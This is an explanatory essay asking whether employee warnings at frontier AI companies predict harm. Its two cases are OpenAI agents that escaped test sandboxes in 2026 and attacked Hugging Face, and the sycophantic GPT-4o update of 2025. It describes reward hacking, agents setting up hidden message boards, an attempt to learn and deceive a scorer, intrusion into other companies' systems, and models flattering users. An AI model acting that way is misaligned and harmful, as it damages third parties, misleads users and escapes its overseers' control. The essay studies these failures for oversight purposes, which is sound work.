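# Are AI companies' internal warnings about training a reliable signal of risk?

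## What is an internal warning about training, and what would make it reliable?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who work for these companies sometimes object to how their employer trains, tests or guards a model. An internal warning is a concern about a specific risk that an employee, contractor or adviser raises with someone in the company who could act on it.

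An engineer might email her manager to warn that a new training method will produce a dangerous model. The manager has to decide whether to change the plan. A regulator may find the email a year later, and a newspaper reader may hear of it only after something has gone wrong. Each of them has to judge how much to believe the warning. This problem became pressing in 2026, after OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) got out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Newspapers reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns beforehand.

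### How developers build a model, and what staff can object to

Building a model starts with pretraining. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, explains that the model takes in huge quantities of text from books, articles and web pages and learns to predict the next word. At this stage, staff can dispute little besides the data. In its August 2026 technical report on the July attack, OpenAI promised to filter machine-generated training text more strictly, because such text can introduce or reinforce bad behaviour.

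Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer scores the model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might come from a human rater's approval or from winning a game. Developers have shifted effort to this stage as the gains from adding more human text have shrunk. An employee might object to what earns the score, to the tasks themselves, or to a plan to score the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Such objections are hard to check. According to Financiarul, companies run tens of thousands of these exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set them up and monitor them, so people can see scores rise without seeing the habits the model is learning. An engineer who understands the mechanism well may still have no example to show a manager.

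Testing measures what the model can do. Developers sometimes switch off safeguards to see the model's full ability, and they run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Staff can disagree about how good the isolation is and who is watching. They can also disagree about internal use, when employees use a model, often to write code, before its public release or without one. When a model is released, they can disagree about the timing and which safeguards to turn back on.

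Those protections complicate any claim that training alone made a model dangerous. After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that the same trained model can be far more or less hazardous depending on where it runs.

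Objections to training usually involve reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, so training reinforced the copying. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* had already described in December 2016 how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to put collecting reward above every other measure of success.

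An engineer who predicts reward hacking is therefore very likely to be right, so the prediction alone is little evidence of danger. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, and that most cheating consists of looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. To warn of danger, the engineer would also have to predict that the cheating will spread to something that matters.

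One way to find out is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several rival companies, gives the example of a model that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Anyone who reads that line can tell immediately that a web page has hijacked the model.

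Monitorability is how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from its chain of thought or other records. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) shows how it can be lost. The researchers trained models with faulty rewards and had another model look for the resulting cheating. On coding tasks, this monitor caught the cheating when the reasoning stayed wordy and included a draft of the solution, but it had little evidence to use when the reasoning had shrunk to short, uninformative phrases. The highest monitorability score across all models and tasks was 0.34 out of a maximum of 1. A training method with this effect would teach a model to cheat and also make the cheating harder to detect.

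### Training, testing, security or release

Press accounts often conflate different kinds of warning. A quick way to distinguish them is to ask what the company would have had to change if it had acted on the warning.

A warning about the training method concerns the way a model learns or the design it learns with. The nearest well-documented case is about design. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, then safety researchers at OpenAI, say they raised concerns inside the company about possible new architectures (internal designs) that could speed up progress and make models harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. An architecture is not strictly a training method, but both affect whether the finished model still writes its reasoning in words that people can read.

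A warning about testing and monitoring calls for a different response than a warning about training. Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report. OpenAI could have fully addressed that concern without changing how it trained the models.

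Warnings about the security of a company's own systems are mainly about thieves and spies. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had complained to its leaders and board about security so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about its technology relatively easily (NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo about Chinese infiltration. This danger exists even if the model never misbehaves, and a company with good security could still train its models badly, or the reverse.

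Finally, staff can object to a release, and the remedy is to hold the model back. DT Next reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

A quick reader of that same article could conclude that the two employees had warned about training. The article moves from the emails about monitoring to bugs that outside researchers found in OpenAI's systems, and then quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, who blamed "very bad security, and also sloppy model training practices". Kokotajlo's criticism did concern training, but he made it from outside the company and after the attack. The economist Daron Acemoglu made the argument more fully in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), where he wrote that training that rewards narrow measures such as user approval and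 task completion encourages cheating and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. He may well be right, but his article is public commentary on events that had already happened, so it cannot count as a warning that a company received and ignored.

Incidents tend to have more than one cause, and a warning deserves credit only for the part it described. OpenAI's own account of the July attack includes both failed containment and training that had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. The attack is fairly direct evidence for the emails about monitoring. It doesn't support the memo about Chinese infiltration, and it would support a warning about rewards only if somebody had given one.

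"Warning" can also mean a signal from a machine. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) describes warning signs that models were already escaping their test environments in the weeks before the attack. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. An alert like this shows that the company could have known something was wrong, but not what will happen next or why. It becomes a warning like the engineer's only after someone looks at it, draws a conclusion and escalates it (passes it to a person with more authority to act).

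Warnings from people vary just as much in how specific they are. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator thezvi, collects some of the three researchers' public posts. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and in the same post backed a proposal for the industry to avoid "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out in internal numbers instead of words. Nothing that happens next year could settle Korbak's remark or Balesni's estimate. But the warning about neuralese concerns a specific design choice and implies a result people can look for, that monitors will catch less misbehaviour.

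Complaints about culture are the hardest to judge right or wrong. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Almost any later accident would seem to confirm this, so no single accident is strong evidence for it. Such a complaint may still help explain why a company overruled a more specific warning.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

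Whether warnings are reliable depends partly on what one counts. The hit rate is the share of serious incidents that came after a relevant warning. The false-alarm rate is the share of uneventful cases in which somebody gave a warning. Precision is the share of staff warnings that were followed by the harm they described.

Warnings can have a high hit rate (the share of incidents that were preceded by a warning) but low precision (the share of warnings that were followed by an incident), or the reverse. If someone at a company objected to every training run, the hit rate would be perfect, but every safe run would also have a warning before it, so the manager would learn nothing from the next objection. At a company where people speak up only when they are certain, precision might be high while most incidents happen without a warning. The public mostly sees hits, because reporters look for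 old warning emails after a disaster and hardly anyone looks for them after an uneventful launch.

Warnings that companies act on distort the count in the other direction. If a developer drops a training method because an engineer objected, the harm doesn't happen and her warning looks like a false alarm. GPT-6.1 Astra has this problem because nobody will learn what its release would have done as long as OpenAI withholds it.

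Warnings are reliable in the everyday sense if most of them turn out to be right, meaning their precision is high. They can also be reliable enough to justify a response even if most come to nothing. This requires that warnings be more common before trouble than at other times, and that the burden of responding be small compared with the harm it might prevent. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about automated monitors, arguing that one that often raises false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again takes little effort.

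OpenAI has since built something like this second meaning into its procedures. The company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a serious alert about it and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes sense even without assuming that most alerts are correct.

The manager has to decide which responses the engineer's warning justifies. It might easily be enough to justify reading a sample of the model's reasoning that afternoon, but nowhere near enough to justify abandoning a method that took months to develop. A manager who overrules her isn't necessarily being reckless. Korbak and colleagues warn that directly training a model's chain of thought could make it a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions, but they accept that the same practice could make the model reason more safely. A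 regulator can demand records and a manager can order a test, but a newspaper reader has to judge from whatever has become public.

### What the evidence can show

Company post-mortems are the most detailed public accounts of internal warnings. To write its report, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and outputs from millions of past attempts, which no outsider could have done without help. Such a report is good evidence of what the models did and when alerts fired, but weaker evidence of what managers knew and why they made the decisions they did. OpenAI left its handling of alignment incidents to a separate, continuing review, and conceded only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also states that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI has an interest in the answer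 and is estimating how a system it expanded after the attack would have performed beforehand.

Leaked messages have one great advantage, which is that hindsight cannot have changed them. If an email predates the attack, its author really did say it beforehand. What readers usually get, however, is a newspaper's paraphrase of the messages somebody chose to show it. The Times saw the emails about monitoring, and unnamed workers supplied the claim that no additional security protocols followed. An executive's careful reply in some other thread would not necessarily have reached the reporters. (The Times also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

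Anonymous interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but their errors can be hard to trace. A few days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, an unnamed person quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said that three of OpenAI's models had taken part, and that one of them was misaligned and had not gone through some of the usual training techniques. That claim would interest anyone looking for a training failure, but the following month OpenAI counted two models. The source may have been confused in the first days, or the source and OpenAI may have counted differently. Because the source is unnamed, readers can't ask. The five people in the Reuters report support one another, although they described old worries to a reporter after the attack and other security failures had made those worries newsworthy.

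Court filings contain precise allegations, but only about matters relevant to the case. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged a man who was then an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV, a filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for staff to find internal documents about executives' travel. If a court accepts that allegation, it will give some support to the old complaints about how much information any employee could access, but the allegation doesn't concern how OpenAI trains its models.

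Open letters are signed, so readers can judge the signatories' expertise and interests. Korbak, Balesni and Wang published theirs on October 8, 2026, about a week after OpenAI fired them. In a post that day, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he had spent months raising the concern that "we're losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think". This is his own account, given during a dispute, and OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. But CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company agreed with the letter that keeping frontier models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. That agreement is better evidence than either side's description of its own conduct, because it comes from the company the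 signatories are in dispute with.

Wang put the number of people who had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development at 1,386, and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier developers. If her guess is close, the worry is widespread. But the petition is about the speed of development, and a large number of signatures doesn't make it a prediction about any particular training method.

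These sources mainly show whether someone gave a warning and what happened to it, not whether the warning was correct. A claim about training is easier to check than a complaint about culture, because researchers can test it. Financiarul reports that after Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts, the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This supports the engineer's most important inference, that a model which learns to cheat on tasks may do harm elsewhere. However, Anthropic already knew about the shortcuts, and the harm took place in a simulation. Her manager could fairly reply that the company's own training run might contain fewer such loopholes, though she could fairly question how he would know that with tens of thousands of exercises running.

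## What was OpenAI told before its agents attacked Hugging Face?

Some commentators cite the July attack as proof that OpenAI ignored its own staff. Readers can check that claim against an unusually full public record. OpenAI has published a dated log of events and let two outside research groups study the agents' reasoning, and the New York Times has since described emails between employees and executives.

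### From a missing file in May to the attack in July

The trouble began on May 8, when an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files stored online but had no internet access. OpenAI says it never meant to set an impossible task. After working for a long time, the agent tried to break into one of the few services it could reach, an internal store of software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On May 12 an agent with a similar problem used the store to leave a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an unauthorised message board.

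On May 13 an agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face with a user's login token that it had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI disclosed this search in August. Reuters later reported, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, had found evidence of further activity. The evidence indicated that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and, from May 13, used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like a search for weak points, though they stressed that they had no evidence of a breach. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already disclosed the May 13 event. OpenAI had disclosed the use of the token, but the researchers said the probing went beyond what the company had described.

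By May 26, agents had found a way through the package store to the open internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI reports this in a single sentence and does not identify the team or say whether the team told anyone else.

The same habits appeared in testing in June. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and on June 26 agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package store. On-call staff let the test continue after the alert on June 27. The responders saw that the agents were using the store both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network.

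Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store out of service. Responders who investigated the next day found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, launched a rebuilt version and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it, or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating.

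OpenAI approved new tests on July 7. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The first agents in its data started running at about 21:00 UTC that evening. OpenAI logged agents reaching the public internet again at six minutes past midnight, and within a day they had a new message board. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach internal data and copy private code.

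Many of these agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected an automated scorer to reject answers they had not obtained in the intended way. METR says they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI was not actually running such a check. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's explanation is probably better, because the agents' reasons were one of the main things it investigated, although it had to rely heavily on an AI model to read the transcripts.

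OpenAI did not knowingly stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that a week passed before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

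Even then, OpenAI found out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face indirectly. The July 19 alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of that attack. While investigating it on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had taken some of them. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Its staff described the events of May at a security conference on August 5, and the two long reports came out on August 26.

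### The emails to executives

None of those accounts mentioned a staff protest. The claim that staff protested appeared on September 29 in the New York Times article that DT Next reprinted, and some parts of the claim are better supported than others.

The reporters saw the emails in which two employees complained about the monitoring of tests. According to the article, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The article does not say explicitly whether the reporters read this reply or heard about it, but it refers to "exchanges" between employees and executives, which suggests that they saw both sides.

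The account of what happened next, including the claim that OpenAI added no security protocols, relies on unnamed workers. Two employees also said that workers had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed each one or acted too slowly. The reporters saw other messages in which staff asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, but the claim about how the company treated those questions also comes from the workers.

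Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any security report or concern seriously. He said it had internal channels for reporting safety issues, had slowed some AI development, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the Times printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with executives.

Two missing details limit what the emails can prove. The article dates them only to "months before" the attack, so they could have come before or after the internal team's observation in May. It also doesn't identify the models, so the two employees may have been writing about different tests from the ones that went wrong. The executives' answer was about releasing models on time, but about 95% of the agents that METR linked to the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The other 5%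 or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release.

They were still right about the weakness. OpenAI acknowledges that before the attack it had monitored models' reasoning mainly in coding work by its own employees, rather than in research runs. In late September OpenAI disclosed that a review had found other instances of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI employees learned of their AI's part in malicious activity on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after an outside group had found it.

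However, the warning about monitoring didn't require much foresight, because a similar email would have been right at Google, Meta or Anthropic. According to the same Times article, those companies have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge.

### Was OpenAI warned?

On the day the Times article appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus published *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), adding that the company "raced ahead, anyway". The evidence supports the headline if it means that two employees told executives the company was watching its tests too loosely. But no public evidence shows that anyone told executives the agents would escape and attack another company, or that OpenAI's training was making them likely to do so.

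Part of the confusion comes from counting automated alerts as warnings. Software raised the alerts of June 27 and July 5, and each was about something that had already started. Sabin's statement that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them is still a fair description of the weeks before the attack.

Staff added some judgement of their own when they investigated the alerts, and the internal team noticed the message board in late May without an alert, as far as OpenAI's account shows. The people who made these observations may have been worried, but OpenAI doesn't report that any of them objected to the training or the tests continuing. The only advice it records came from the on-call staff on June 27, who recommended letting the run continue.

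The emails and related messages are the only known signals in which employees took a concern to people with the authority to change the company's plans. The concern was about monitoring, not training methods. The Times did not name the two employees. They were not necessarily among the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, although thezvi quotes a commenter who considers those three central to the METR and Redwood investigation.

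The probing of May 13 doesn't count as a warning because, on the evidence so far, nobody at OpenAI noticed it until much later, so managers had nothing to overrule. It still matters for judging the company's monitoring, since it shows what OpenAI could have learned from its own records.

A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the documented decision to let a run continue came a month later, after the alert of June 27. Some press summaries combine these events, which makes the story sound more damning than the evidence allows. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This suggests that the same people watched an escape and chose to ignore it. But different people may have made the later decision, and they may never have heard from the team that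 saw the access in May.

### What training had rewarded

If anyone at OpenAI had warned about training before July, later events would have strongly supported the warning. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning of past training runs and found that agents had repeatedly earned rewards for methods nobody intended. One example was the agent that copied a hidden piece of software. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser gave it full control of the machine. It used that control to change the time and was rewarded. Training had therefore taught it to look for improper methods when it lacked the proper tool.

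OpenAI found that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during one training run for the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, increased sharply.

OpenAI has a plausible explanation for the message board. It trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that agents kept trying to collaborate where the tool was unavailable. In rare cases, agents improvised a channel during training and were rewarded for it, which probably made them more likely to do the same during tests. OpenAI adds that the agents that started the July boards had trained during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet were open. The events of May were therefore a sign of the problem, and they also seem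 to have contributed to it.

All of this comes from what OpenAI calls retrospective reviews, in which it used its latest techniques and knew what to look for. OpenAI also explains why staff might have missed the pattern at the time. Developers often want an agent to find a clever shortcut, so it is hard to tell resourcefulness from cheating. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but there are so many tasks, and the equipment is so unstable, that some will always be impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's report mentions no employee who had pointed any of this out before July. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because the report is about technical lessons and did not set out to list staff objections.

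METR and Redwood questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but their report's core findings and day-by-day account of the attack contain no evidence that staff had flagged the training problem beforehand. The closest evidence is a remark several researchers made after the attack, that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. METR doesn't say when the researchers first noticed this. Another researcher, also speaking afterwards, said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they followed requests from other agents.

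The lack of a reported warning isn't strong evidence that nobody gave one. Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, and they covered only the period from June 26, after the crucial weeks in May. An engineer may well have written a memo about these rewards in April. But there is no public sign of one so far, so the evidence doesn't support citing the Hugging Face attack as a case of ignored warnings about training methods.

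### Could acting on the signals have prevented the attack?

OpenAI conceded only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It doesn't say which signals, and an earlier response might not have succeeded. Others have reported the concession in stronger terms. Reuters wrote that the signals "should have" triggered a response, and according to Constantin's headline, OpenAI said that they could have prevented the breach.

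OpenAI's response in early July is the best guide to what an earlier one would have achieved. The company shut down the compromised store, which also erased the message board. It fixed the flaw and revoked the agents' credentials, but the agents were back on the internet within hours of the tests resuming. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on June 27 and made the same repairs, the repairs would probably have failed in the same way, about a week sooner. The staff would have needed to keep the tests off until the company could contain agents that kept looking for a way out.

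Knowing about the message board might have persuaded them to do that. A single software flaw can be repaired, but hundreds of agents sharing what they have learned about getting around controls call for a different test environment, because closing one route leaves them free to search for the next together. The responders of June 27 knew part of this, and the leaders who handled the July outage knew the rest, including clear evidence that an intruder had administrator control. If they had combined this information before July 7, they would have had good reason not to restart the tests, and the attack might well not have happened.

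In principle, the late-May observation offered a better chance because it came more than six weeks before the attack. Closing the route then would also have shortened the period in which training could reward agents for using it. But in May the board would have looked odd rather than alarming, because the agents were mostly asking one another for missing files. A manager who heard about it could reasonably have asked for a repair and moved on. It is not known whether any manager heard about it.

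Outside researchers have made a stronger claim about the probing of May 13. Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that catching it "could’ve prevented the later incident". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the hacking a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent the July breach. They may be right, although both spoke in hindsight, and Wiedermann-Moeller also favours a pause in AI development. An alert security team would certainly have told Hugging Face and had the stolen accounts locked, but that alone wouldn't have changed what happened in July. Catching the probing would have helped only if someone had then asked why an agent in a training exercise was hunting through another company's website, and had looked for the same behaviour in other runs.

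Acting on the employees' emails would probably have helped, because the agents made so little effort to hide their reasoning. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." OpenAI also says the models reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive the scorer. A person or monitoring program reading the message board line would have detected at once that the agents were no longer isolated. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, and the agents' openness makes that estimate easier to believe.

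Still, OpenAI did receive an alert on June 27, and the people who investigated it correctly identified its source. They lacked a reason to stop the run, or perhaps a rule requiring them to. The monitoring the employees wanted would have produced more such alerts, but the company's response would have depended on how staff weighed each one against the schedule. The executives' reported answer suggests how staff might have weighed them.

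If anyone had warned OpenAI about training, the warning would have taken longer to act on, because OpenAI would have had to find and repair the faulty tasks among an enormous number, and perhaps retrain the model. Acting on it might also have done more good, since a model that had not learned to seek out improper tools would have been safer in any environment with a security hole. Removing the worst of the impossible tasks would have been easier. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the way the test requires, and OpenAI considers impossible tasks one of the main conditions for the attack. An employee could have had the worst ones removed without predicting anything about Hugging Face, and this would have eliminated most of what the agents were discussing on the board.

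## Did testers foresee the sycophantic ChatGPT of April 2025?

An earlier episode at OpenAI has a link to training, which the record of the Hugging Face attack lacks. In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some of its testers had doubts about the new version, but OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with people too much. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed its training and didn't mention the testers. It described their doubts three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

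### What changed in training

By April 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers test many small training changes separately, combine the ones they want and evaluate the resulting model. After pretraining, the model learns from examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe, helpful and popular with users. The model learns from the combined rating, so the weight given to each signal affects how it behaves.

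The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response because it agrees with them. Other changes in the update were meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

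An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks whether a bad business idea is a good one. The usual reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 4 and the flattering answer 9. If the ratings count for a quarter of the total, the honest answer still wins by 7 points to 6, and a test of this change alone would find nothing wrong. A second change with the same scores and weight would also look harmless alone. But together the two changes count for half the total, so the flattering answer wins by 7 points to 6 and training makes flattery more likely.

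The real changes were probably more complicated than this. Memory, for example, is not a reward signal, and OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives the actual weights or reports a test that removed one change at a time to see which mattered. In the April post, OpenAI said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two explanations are compatible, and both include users' approval as part of the cause.

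ChatGPT's sycophancy fits the definition of reward hacking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their responses. As usual with reward hacking, the general risk was easy to predict, but foreseeing that this particular mixture of changes would make ChatGPT sycophantic would have been much harder.

### What the tests showed and what the testers said

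Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. These covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do but also included questions about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

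OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Users who got the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI measures success in these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test, so the result was poor evidence that the answers had improved.

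Experienced staff also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. However, the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it, and rolled out the update on April 24 and 25.

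By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

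Some press accounts made the testers sound more forceful than this. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, a reposted Cointelegraph article, has a headline that suggests a clear warning, but the text quotes the phrase "slightly off". OpenAI says managers considered the testers' doubts but gave more weight to other evidence. The software developer Simon Willison was closer to this account when he wrote that the company's biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

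### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation published in November 2025 and based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers had created many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best in an A/B test. Users preferred its responses and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

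The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, performed the vibe check. One member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. According to the article, HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. In making its decision, the company gave performance metrics more weight than the team's concerns, according to the Times.

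This warning is more specific than the one in OpenAI's post. If the team had a channel about sycophancy before the launch, it is odd that OpenAI says hands-on testing never explicitly flagged it. Perhaps the discussion never entered the formal test results. The Times does not quote the messages or say who read them, so the people who approved the launch may have heard only that something felt off. The employees were also speaking months later, when everyone knew what had been wrong with HH. But OpenAI's admission that testers had doubts is very likely true, because the company published it within a week of the withdrawal and it made the company look worse.

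The Decoder, a news site, wrote in its account of the Times story that the team had "warned against the release", but the Times did not report that anyone on the team asked for a delay. A manager might respond differently to hearing that a model feels wrong than to hearing that the company shouldn't launch it.

The article also gives a reason to doubt that users returning to HH more often meant it was a better model. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use chatbots more.

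### How much did the testers foresee?

The testers talked to the chatbot and noticed a real problem that the measurements had missed. According to the Times, they had identified it as sycophancy. The case is good evidence that experienced staff can notice problems a company has not yet learned to measure.

Neither account says the testers found the cause. Teams from across the company met on the Monday after the launch, examined what had gone into HH and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Before then, the only reported doubts were about how the model talked. Those were warnings about a result of training, so anyone who took them seriously would still have had to work out which change to undo.

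Neither account suggests that the testers predicted how serious the harm might be. Users complained about HH mainly because it was absurd. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The article does not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, so it does not show that they were the harm Model Behavior foresaw.

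The testers' record is harder to judge because of GG, the late-March update that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. The company described the update as having more balanced responses, but GG was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. The Times doesn't say whether Model Behavior had objected to GG in March. The testers may have caught the extreme version of the problem and missed a milder one that lasted much longer, or OpenAI may have overruled them twice.

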